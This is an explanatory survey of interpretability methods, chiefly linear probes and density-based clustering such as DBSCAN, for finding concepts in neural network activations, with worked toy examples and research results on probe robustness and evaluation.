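# Linear Probes and Density-Based Clustering for Finding Concepts in Model Representations

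## What it means to find a concept in a model's activations

Linear probing and density-based clustering are two methods for studying what a neural network has learned. Both analyze the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a concept, labels examples that have it and examples that lack it, and fits a linear classifier that uses the activations to tell the two groups apart. Density-based clustering doesn't require labels. It finds groups of activations that lie close together and are surrounded by sparser regions, and the researcher then tries to work out what the members of each group have in common.

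The two methods belong to interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore start without a list of the distinctions that a trained network draws.

### Activations as points in a space

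A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to it: an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Writing h(ℓ) for a token's vector after layer ℓ,

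h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token or one input. In large models, it has thousands of components. Treated as points, the activations a layer produces for many inputs form a cloud, which is the layer's representation of those inputs.

Suppose a layer represented each word with only two numbers, and six words came out as dog (4, 1), cat (5, 2), horse (4, 3), cup (1, 1), plate (0, 2) and spoon (1, 3). On a graph, the animals are on the right and the tableware is on the left. If we were looking for animals, we could use a linear probe, which here could be a rule that calls a word an animal if its first number is above 2.5. Clustering can find the two groups from the gap between them, without a concept chosen in advance, and we can then work out what the words in each group have in common. Real layers have thousands of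 dimensions, too many to plot on a graph, so we use algorithms to find both the rule and the groups.

### Concepts, directions, groups and features

Here, a concept is a property, stated in words, that an input may or may not have, such as "names an animal" or "is in French". Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. The narrower definition is more practical because people can't label examples of a property they can't state. Under this definition, however, clustering may find a robust group that doesn't yet correspond to any concept.

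A direction is a vector φ with the same number of components as the activations. The dot product φ·h, a weighted sum of the components of an activation h, measures how far h lies along φ. In the toy case, the direction (1, 0) separates animals from tableware. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that models encode concepts as directions. The strong version covers all concepts, and the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since probes and steering along single directions often work but there are well-documented nonlinear counterexamples.

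A group is a set of activations that lie close together, and its centroid is their average. The centroid of the three animals is (4.33, 2). A group includes only some of the points in the cloud, whereas a direction gives every point a score.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways, and some mean a single number in a vector. Barez and colleagues mean a geometric structure in the activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so that raising or suppressing the structure changes what the model does. Most directions and groups in the literature have not passed this causal test, so it is safer to call them "candidate features", which marks them as worth testing without yet claiming that the model uses them. Even a direction that passes the test, such as one that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, may be one of several structures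 that encode the same concept.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In concept detection ("does this text mention dogs?") and steering ("make the output less sycophantic"), the concept is an input because someone has named it before the work begins. In other tasks the concept is an output, as when a researcher asks which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it.

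A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list z, which is often much longer than x and has nearly every entry equal to zero. Its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², while a penalty or a hard limit keeps z sparse. To name an entry of z, or feature, a person or another language model reads the texts that give it high values and looks for what they share, such as the Byzantine Empire as a subject. Researchers have disputed whether these features are stable, because SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report more favourable evidence. About 70% of the features in their SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries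 had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries.

On 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE entries did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. But for generating hypotheses about headlines and political speeches, a pipeline with an SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than pipelines without one. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction carries less information than the original activation, which is a disadvantage when the concept is fixed in advance. However, a plain classifier can detect only concepts that someone has already specified. Errors also do less harm in discovery. Once a candidate concept has a name, people can label new data to check it, so an unreliable feature need not lead to a false conclusion.

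Peng and colleagues make this argument only for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The same reasoning applies to clustering, because a clustering algorithm also returns groups without being given a concept, and a researcher can check each group's proposed name on new data. But evidence that SAEs generate good hypotheses is no reason to believe that clusters would generate equally good ones.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher could not have specified the concept that answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is might not know that it predicts clicks.

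### Predictive and descriptive analysis

Six years earlier, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, had drawn a similar line between kinds of analysis. Predictive analysis measures how well one can predict a given variable from a model's representations, and probing is the main case. It is flexible, since any property with labelled data will do, but it only ever tracks categories that somebody defined beforehand. A sufficiently powerful probe with enough data may also score well on almost any model, which makes its accuracy hard to interpret. Descriptive analysis, which includes clustering and visualisation, starts from the representation itself and can turn up patterns that nobody had hypothesised. When such a method does recover a familiar category, the result is strong evidence, because no label pushed it there. The price is control: clusterings tend to follow whatever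 dominates the space, often word identity or word sense, and miss the rest. (Michael and colleagues went on to propose a hybrid, latent subclass learning, in which a probe trained on a yes-or-no question sorts the positives into subclasses.)

Some researchers call structure that appears without detailed labels "emergent", and this report uses the word in the same sense. An emergent concept is a candidate concept suggested by a group of activations that was found without labels, and someone names it only afterwards. This sense is unrelated to "emergent abilities", the skills that appear in models as they get larger.

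The descriptive line of work goes back to small networks of the 1980s. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) ran cluster analyses on the internal activations of a network trained on strings from an artificial grammar. The landmark study for words is Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in at each step, to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary was represented by 31 digits, one of them a 1 and the rest 0, so the inputs themselves contained no information about grammar or meaning. After six passes through the data, Elman froze the network, ran the sentences through again, and averaged the 150-number internal vectors recorded for each word. Hierarchical (not density-based)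 clustering of the 29 averages produced a tree that separated nouns from verbs. It divided the verbs by whether they take a direct object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans apart from other animals.

Elman then put an invented word, "zog", wherever "man" had stood, and without further training "zog" landed in the tree where "man" had been.

A footnote in the same paper weakens the result. Tony Plate had pointed out to Elman that the network's internal state depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of one class tend to follow the same words. Averaging over contexts could therefore pull "dog" and "cat" together even in a network that had learned nothing. The zog result is open to the same objection, since "zog" appeared in the contexts of "man". To address this, Elman also clustered the individual occurrences. Groups can result from how the researcher prepared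 the activations, and this has remained a problem for clustering ever since.

### Two scores

Probes and clusterings need different measures of success. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on the threshold for calling an example positive. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Google's *ROC and AUC* gives the example of a spam filter with a value of 1, which rates every spam message above every legitimate one.

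For a clustering the common measure is the adjusted Rand index, or ARI, which compares two groupings of the same items. It goes through all pairs of items and counts those on which the groupings agree, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. It then corrects for chance:

ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement).

According to the documentation for *adjusted_rand_score*, a function in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, random groupings score close to 0, identical groupings score exactly 1, and the lowest possible score is −0.5.

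In the toy example, suppose "horse" moves from (4, 3) to (0.5, 3), among the tableware. The animal now has the higher first number in seven of the nine animal-utensil pairs, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 7/9, or about 0.78. A clustering would now group "horse" with the cup, plate and spoon. That clustering agrees with the true categories on 10 of the 15 pairs of words, but 7.6 agreements would be expected by chance, so the ARI is (10 − 7.6)/(15 − 7.6), or about 0.32.

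A low ARI need not mean that the clustering has failed. It may have followed a real division that the labels ignore.

### Readable, grouped, used

Finding a concept in a model's activations can mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the others. The concept may be *readable*, meaning that a linear probe can recover it. The inputs may be *grouped* by it, meaning that activations that share the concept cluster together, apart from the rest. Or the concept may be *used*, meaning that altering that part of the activation changes the model's behaviour.

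*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple network that takes strings of binary digits and answers two yes-or-no questions about each, one about an "easy" feature, which is a linear function of the digits, and one about a "hard", highly nonlinear feature. The network answers both perfectly on strings it has not seen. Its last step is a linear classification, so both features can be read linearly from the layer just before the output, and the network uses both. But the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in that layer (the spread of the cloud), and the hard one for only about 5%. When the activations are plotted along the directions of greatest variance, they form clear clusters by the easy feature, but the hard feature has no visible influence, even though the network uses it.

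If we remove the output for the easy question after training, the layer before it still computes exactly the same numbers. The easy feature is therefore just as readable and the clusters are still there, even though no remaining answer depends on that feature.

The third combination occurs in the raw input of XOR, which Lampinen and colleagues use to illustrate nonlinear features. The input is two binary digits, and the concept is "the digits differ". The four possible inputs sit at the corners of a square. Repeated many times with a little noise, they form four tight groups, each pure. A network trained on XOR uses the concept, but no linear probe on the two digits can find it. A probe with weights a and b gives the positives scores of a and b, and the negatives scores of 0 and a + b. Both pairs have the same midpoint, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights.

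Larger systems show the same gaps. In the controlled tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes accurately recovered properties that the model did not need for its task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that cover the objects changes the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer changes the answer.

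A claim that a network uses a concept is also a claim about where in the network it is used. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a tiny network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds three values, i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output depends only on the second. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first value, but changing that value has no effect on the output, even though i and j both contribute to the sum.

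Whether a language model uses a concept that a probe finds is often a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split Gemma-2-9B's activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truthfulness probe, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. So the probe had picked up some features that the model uses, along with many that had little effect on its answers. These results come from one probe on one model, and the proportions could well differ elsewhere.

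Only an intervention of this kind can establish that the model uses a concept. But Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers intervene on candidates they have already located, generally with regression, clustering or a search for high-variance directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that training SAEs to minimise squared error also favours high-variance features. A feature like the hard one in the small network, which accounts for 5% of the variance, may never be tested unless somebody already suspects it is there.

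## How a linear probe detects a concept chosen in advance

The linear probe comes from work on image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) wanted to know what each layer of a network contributes. They trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), on each layer's activation h to predict the class of the image. The softmax turns one score per class into probabilities that add up to 1. Training the probes did not affect the network, and they compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once.

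In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into classes, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, with almost no increases along the way. Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so it can't add information about the image. Alain and Bengio attribute the drop to later layers putting the existing information into a more convenient form. The bytes of an image file contain everything in the picture, but a person reading a printout of them couldn't quickly find a lion. A probe's score measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a concept, so a low score does not show that the information is missing.

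Researchers usually use probes on language models to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. To build a probe, they define the concept, collect labelled examples, choose a layer and token, fit a direction, set a threshold and test the probe on new data.

### Writing the examples

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They first wrote a definition of each concept that listed the features a text must have to count as an example. They then needed texts with and without the concept that were otherwise alike, because a classifier will use any difference that helps separate the two groups.

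To build labelled pairs of passages, the researchers took 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg e-books. For each template, GPT-4o wrote two new passages with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In a pair for ambition, the passage with the concept is *"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently*, and the one without it is *"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty*. Both contain a short remark, a speaker and a manner of speaking, so neither length nor grammar reveals which passage has the concept.

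A language model does not always follow its prompt, so Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o label every passage again from the definition. They first revised the labeling prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on over 90% of at least 360 passages. They kept only the pairs whose two passages got opposite labels. This left 11,854 passages for ambition, of which they used 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings (validation) and 20% for the final test. They acknowledge that the test set resembles the training set more than real text would, because the same model wrote all the passages.

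Labels in established datasets can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to judge whether 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, were grammatical. The majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of the sentences. If the majority verdicts were right, a perfect grammar detector would score only 75% on these sentences.

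### Choosing a layer and a token

A language model produces one activation per token at every layer, but a basic probe takes one vector per text. Most researchers use the activation of the last token. In most language models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. The main alternative is to average the activations of all the tokens.

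A probe for ambition on Llama-3-8B's last token scored close to 50% at layer 0, where each token's vector still depends only on that token. It scored 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32, the last layer. Averaging the token vectors worked better than using only the last one at most layers. Averaging scored 87% even at layer 0, which suggests that a probe can score well from vocabulary alone.

Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they fit a probe at each one and compare the results. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer by cross-validated AUROC, which involves fitting the probe on part of the training data and scoring it on the rest, with each part held out in turn. Choosing the layer by its test-set score instead would inflate the result, because with dozens of layers, one is likely to score well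 by luck.

### Fitting the direction

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training examples and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, which matters when activations have thousands of components and there are only a few hundred examples. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

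The difference-of-means direction requires no fitting. It runs from the centroid of the negatives to the centroid of the positives:

w = (1/n₊) Σ h₊ − (1/n₋) Σ h₋.

Suppose the positives are (2, 1), (3, 2), (3, 0) and (4, 1), and the negatives are (0, 1), (1, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The centroids are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so w = (2, 0) and the score is twice the first number. The positives score 4, 6, 6 and 8, and the negatives score 0, 2, 2 and 4. Of the 16 positive-negative pairs, the positive scores higher in 15, and one pair ties at 4. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 15.5/16, or about 0.97. The tied examples are both at (2, 1), so no classifier could separate them.

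Logistic regression finds the same direction here, because the points are symmetric about the line where the second number is 1. Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever, because every point apart from the tied pair is on the correct side of the line where the first number is 2, so larger weights always lower the first term of the loss.

The difference of means does not account for how points vary within each class, so it and logistic regression give different directions when the points spread along a diagonal. For example, with positives at (1, 0) and (5, 4) and negatives at (0, 0) and (4, 4), the difference of means is (1, 0). This direction ranks the negative (4, 4) above the positive (1, 0), for an AUROC of 0.75. With a light penalty, logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), which gives both positives a score of 1 and both negatives a score of 0.

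A yes-or-no answer from the probe also requires a threshold. In the first example, a threshold of 5 misses one positive and raises no false alarms, while a threshold of 3 catches every positive but raises one false alarm. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests.

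The last step is to score the probe on examples that were not used to fit it or to choose the layer and threshold.

### From token scores to one score per text

A concept may occupy only a few words of a long text, and averaging the probe's scores over all tokens can hide it. For a linear probe, this average is the same as the score of the average activation. Suppose one token in a hundred scores 8 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.08, which is lower than for a text in which every token scores a meaningless 0.1. Taking the maximum token score instead gives 8 for the first text and 0.1 for the second.

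Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that most tokens in a passage about a concept show little sign of it. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens depicting the concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call these high-scoring tokens SuperActivators, and predict that the concept is present if a text or image contains any.

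They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and is 1 at best. With linear probes on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, using the highest-scoring token gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a collection of photographs, compared with 0.67 for averaging. Scores were lower on text, but the highest-scoring token still beat averaging, by 0.64 to 0.51 on the PERSUADE dataset, 0.70 to 0.52 on El Capitan and 0.45 to 0.28 on an extended version of GoEmotions. On all three text datasets, a single summary token did better than averaging but worse than the highest-scoring token. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of in-concept tokens exceeded the threshold.

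Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation, which assumes an attention head that both attends to tokens along a concept direction and writes along that direction. They prove that such a head multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by 1 + λγV from one layer to the next, where λ is the strength of the writing, γ is the strength of the attention along the direction, and V is an attention-weighted variance of the scores. When the scores are skewed upwards, the gaps near the top grow fastest, so the scores of a few tokens separate from the rest. The proof covers an idealised head and does not explain where the initial skew comes from.

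Averaging also worked poorly in another test, for which Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 32-sentence stories with the concept in only two sentences. The probe's output generally rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell back afterwards when its input was the latest token's activation. This pattern disappeared when the input was a running average of the activations of all tokens so far.

### Probes against other detectors

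The broadest comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma-2 models. The concepts come from automatically written descriptions of SAE features. Typical ones are "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person". Each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative texts for training, and 36 of each for testing (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

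GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples by answering instructions while working the concept into its responses. The Gemma model under study writes the ordinary negatives by answering instructions with no concept attached. The test set also contains hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini uses a word related to the concept in a different sense. Each detector scores the tokens, and the benchmark pools these scores into one score per text. Wu and colleagues describe the pooling as a maximum in one place and a mean in another.

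| Detector | AUROC, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Average AUROC, four settings |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| Prompting | 0.921 | 0.929 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. On average it, the probe and the difference of means did not differ significantly. Prompting means asking a language model to rate how far the concept is present, and the bag of words is a logistic regression on word counts that never sees an activation. (SAEs and clustering have scores on AxBench too, which belong with the results on clustering.)

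Prompted models do much worse than probes on some questions. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect hallucination, or invented content in a model's answers. On the HaluEval dataset, a logistic probe on the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B was right 92.8% of the time, while GPT-4o with a prompt was right 65.2% of the time. On another dataset, FAVA, GPT-4o did better, with 66.9% accuracy to the probe's 57.8%. The comparison favours the probe, because it had labelled examples from each dataset and could learn their peculiarities, while GPT-4o had only the instructions.

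The 113 tasks on which SAE features did no better than raw activations come from Kantamneni and colleagues, and range from spotting front-page headlines to judging logical entailment. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average value differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then chose the best of five kinds of classifier on raw activations by its performance on validation data, and checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the test AUROC. An SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

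Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers did not help, on average, in any of four conditions where data is poor: as few as two training examples, one rare class, up to half the labels flipped, and altered test data. They tested these conditions because SAE features might have helped there, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers.

SAE classifiers beat raw-activation probes most often when only the SAE classifiers could use every token. On 60 of the tasks, SAE classifiers that used each feature's maximum over all tokens beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE classifiers. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes weight the tokens too, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

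### What a bag of words can do

On AxBench, a linear probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B puts 5.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.9% for counting words. So a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a probe has found more than vocabulary.

Part of the reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so differences in how the two models write help to separate the texts. Subject matter may also help, since the positives for a programming concept answer programming instructions, while 70% of the ordinary negatives answer general ones. Wu and colleagues note that the bag of words exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which should make differences in writing less useful, but the training data includes none of them.

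The other part is the choice of concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to describe particular words rather than abstractions. For a concept such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", spotting the right words is most of the task, so a bag of words scores high. AxBench is therefore a reasonable test of whether a method can learn a word-like concept from 144 examples, but a poor test of whether activations represent an abstract concept that different texts express in different words. A better test of that would use concepts on which a bag of words does badly.

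Matched pairs reduce the problem but do not remove it. Abdelwahab and colleagues matched their passages for structure, but averaged word vectors still reached 87% for ambition.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even when the words alone do not reveal the answer, a powerful probe might still score well on almost any model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They tested probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar does not help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Memorising also works on the test text, because it shares most of its words with the training text.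 Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, which measures memorising. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy than the first (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4), so the first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

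Critics agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task nothing like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is higher when a probe needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, so the measure accounts for both without a separate control.

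Researchers still use random labels, but not always to test the same thing. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the real ones, and accuracy fell to around 50%. But any probe trained on random labels should score about 50% on the real ones, however well it can memorise. In a more informative check, they compressed the activations so that the ambition probe had only 40 weights instead of 4,096. It still scored between 75% and 84% at the three layers of Llama-3-8B they report.

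A probe can have high selectivity for the wrong concept, so Barez and colleagues go too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. If every positive example happens to end in a full stop, for instance, a probe can read the full stop from the activations. Assigning labels at random breaks their connection to the full stop as well as to the property, so selectivity is high even if the probe detects only the full stop.

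A better control preserves the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the advantage of early positions but breaks any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on the Llama model and 0.26 on the Qwen model. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but not other cues that the controls don't cover.

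### Cues that come with the label

Kantamneni and colleagues found such a cue by accident. One of their tasks was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people, and a single SAE feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probes used the last token. The ordinary logistic probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Reading the top-scoring examples from unrelated text is an easy check that works for any probe.

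*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on negated statements. These probes may have detected something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences, rather than truth itself.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports the same pattern for language proficiency. Probes that graded writing by language learners lost 37.9% of their performance on collections they had not been trained on. The paper attributes this loss to the probes relying on cues such as the language and topic of the texts.

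### Shifted data

The largest test of probes on unfamiliar data is *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* by Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026). They trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is reliable, using training data that was progressively less similar to the test data. Their measure is 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers and 0 for chance. The most robust of the simple designs, a small neural network on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.63 on short answers when the training and test data came from the same source. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 under larger shifts. The probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57. On long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 with training data from the same source to 0.03 with training data from other datasets.

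These probes were not linear, but Stacey and colleagues used linear ones to find the cause. A linear probe trained and tested within any one of the distributions could still do well, so the activations still contained the information, but their relation to correctness had changed between distributions. For example, if the positives lay to the right of the negatives in one dataset and above them in another, a probe could easily learn to separate them in either dataset, but a probe trained on the first would be useless on the second.

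Defenders of probes reply that much of the failure comes from how people build them, and Stacey and colleagues' own results partly support this. Using the top layer instead of the middle one lowered the score only from 0.63 to 0.54 on familiar data, but from 0.46 to 0.26 when the probe was trained on other datasets. Averaging over the answer's tokens also transferred better than reading one token. A researcher who tests only on familiar data would hardly notice the effect of these choices.

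Combining layers may help too. Beaglehole and colleagues took directions learned from hallucinations in question answering and applied them to hallucinations in general. A logistic probe on the best single layer had an F1 of only 0.244, although its accuracy was 71%. Combining logistic probes across all layers raised the F1 to 0.638.

A probe trained on the original model may stop working on a fine-tuned version (one trained further on new data). Leask and Al Moubayed found that in some cases this is partly because fine-tuning applies a simple transformation to the representation space. The concept may then be as readable as before, but in a slightly different direction.

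Kramár and colleagues offer the most practical defence, developed for probes that had to work on real traffic to Gemini. Existing designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where an attack may take up only a small part of the text. Training on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much, so they changed the pooling instead. One of their designs takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. Another averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Both first pass the activations through a small neural network, so neither is strictly linear. The new pooling handled long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across other kinds of input.

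The best of these probes matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes of this kind. They remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to prevent this.

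Probes degrade less when the test data is closer to the training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a model has mixed up which fact belongs to which entity in its prompt. The probes were not retrained as the test changed in one respect at a time: new names and obligations, new filler text, or more competing facts. On all six models and under all three changes, the probe detected mix-ups better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.100 on average. Elsewhere in the tests, the probe did worse than confidence for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

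These results conflict less than they seem to. Probes still work when the new data differs in a limited way or in a way the designer trained for, but they often fail when the task changes. An AUROC therefore measures a probe's performance on a particular kind of text and should not be treated as a general measure of how well a model represents the concept.

### Readable but unused

A probe could pass all these tests and still detect something that doesn't affect what the model does next. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features that contribute to a probe's score and those that contribute to the model's choice of next token. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the next tokens. Removing the features that contributed only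 to the choice of next token changed that token every time and moved the probe's score by less than 1.

This makes sense for a model that reads a toxic quotation in a harassment report and continues in neutral language, because a probe can detect the toxicity even if the next word doesn't depend on it. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed 25% of the next tokens. Some features contributed to both the probe and the next-token prediction, and removing those changed the next token in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness. Palit and colleagues looked only at the next token, so a feature that left it unchanged might still have affected later text.

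Good detection does not guarantee good control either. On AxBench, the probe and the difference of means detect concepts about equally well, but when Wu and colleagues added each direction to the activations to steer the model, they averaged 0.098 and 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompting scored 0.894. (Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have disputed the benchmark's low steering scores for SAEs, but not its results on detection.)

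## How density-based clustering finds groups without labels

Unlike a probe, a density-based clustering algorithm needs no labels. The analyst has to define what counts as a crowded region, but doesn't have to specify the number of groups.

The running example is seven points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 6, 10, 11 and 12. Most people would see a group of three at each end and a stray point in the middle. The algorithms below do not all produce the same grouping, and the same algorithm can group the points differently under different settings.

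### DBSCAN

Ester, Kriegel and colleagues published DBSCAN in 1996, in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. It has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum number of points, MinPts. The neighbourhood of a point p contains every point within ε of it, including p itself:

N(p) = {q : d(p, q) ≤ ε}.

A core point has at least MinPts points in its neighbourhood, the region within distance ε of it. To build a group, DBSCAN starts at any core point and adds everything in its neighbourhood. If an added point is also a core point, DBSCAN adds that point's neighbourhood too, and continues until no points are left to add. Some members, called border points, lie within ε of a core point but have too few neighbours to be core points. Points that belong to no group are noise.

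With MinPts = 3 and ε = 2, the points 0, 1 and 2 are core points, and so are 10, 11 and 12. Point 6 has no other point within 2, so it is noise. Any radius from 1 to just under 4 gives the same two groups. At ε = 4, the neighbourhood of 6 contains 2, 6 and 10, so 6 becomes a core point and joins all seven points into one group.

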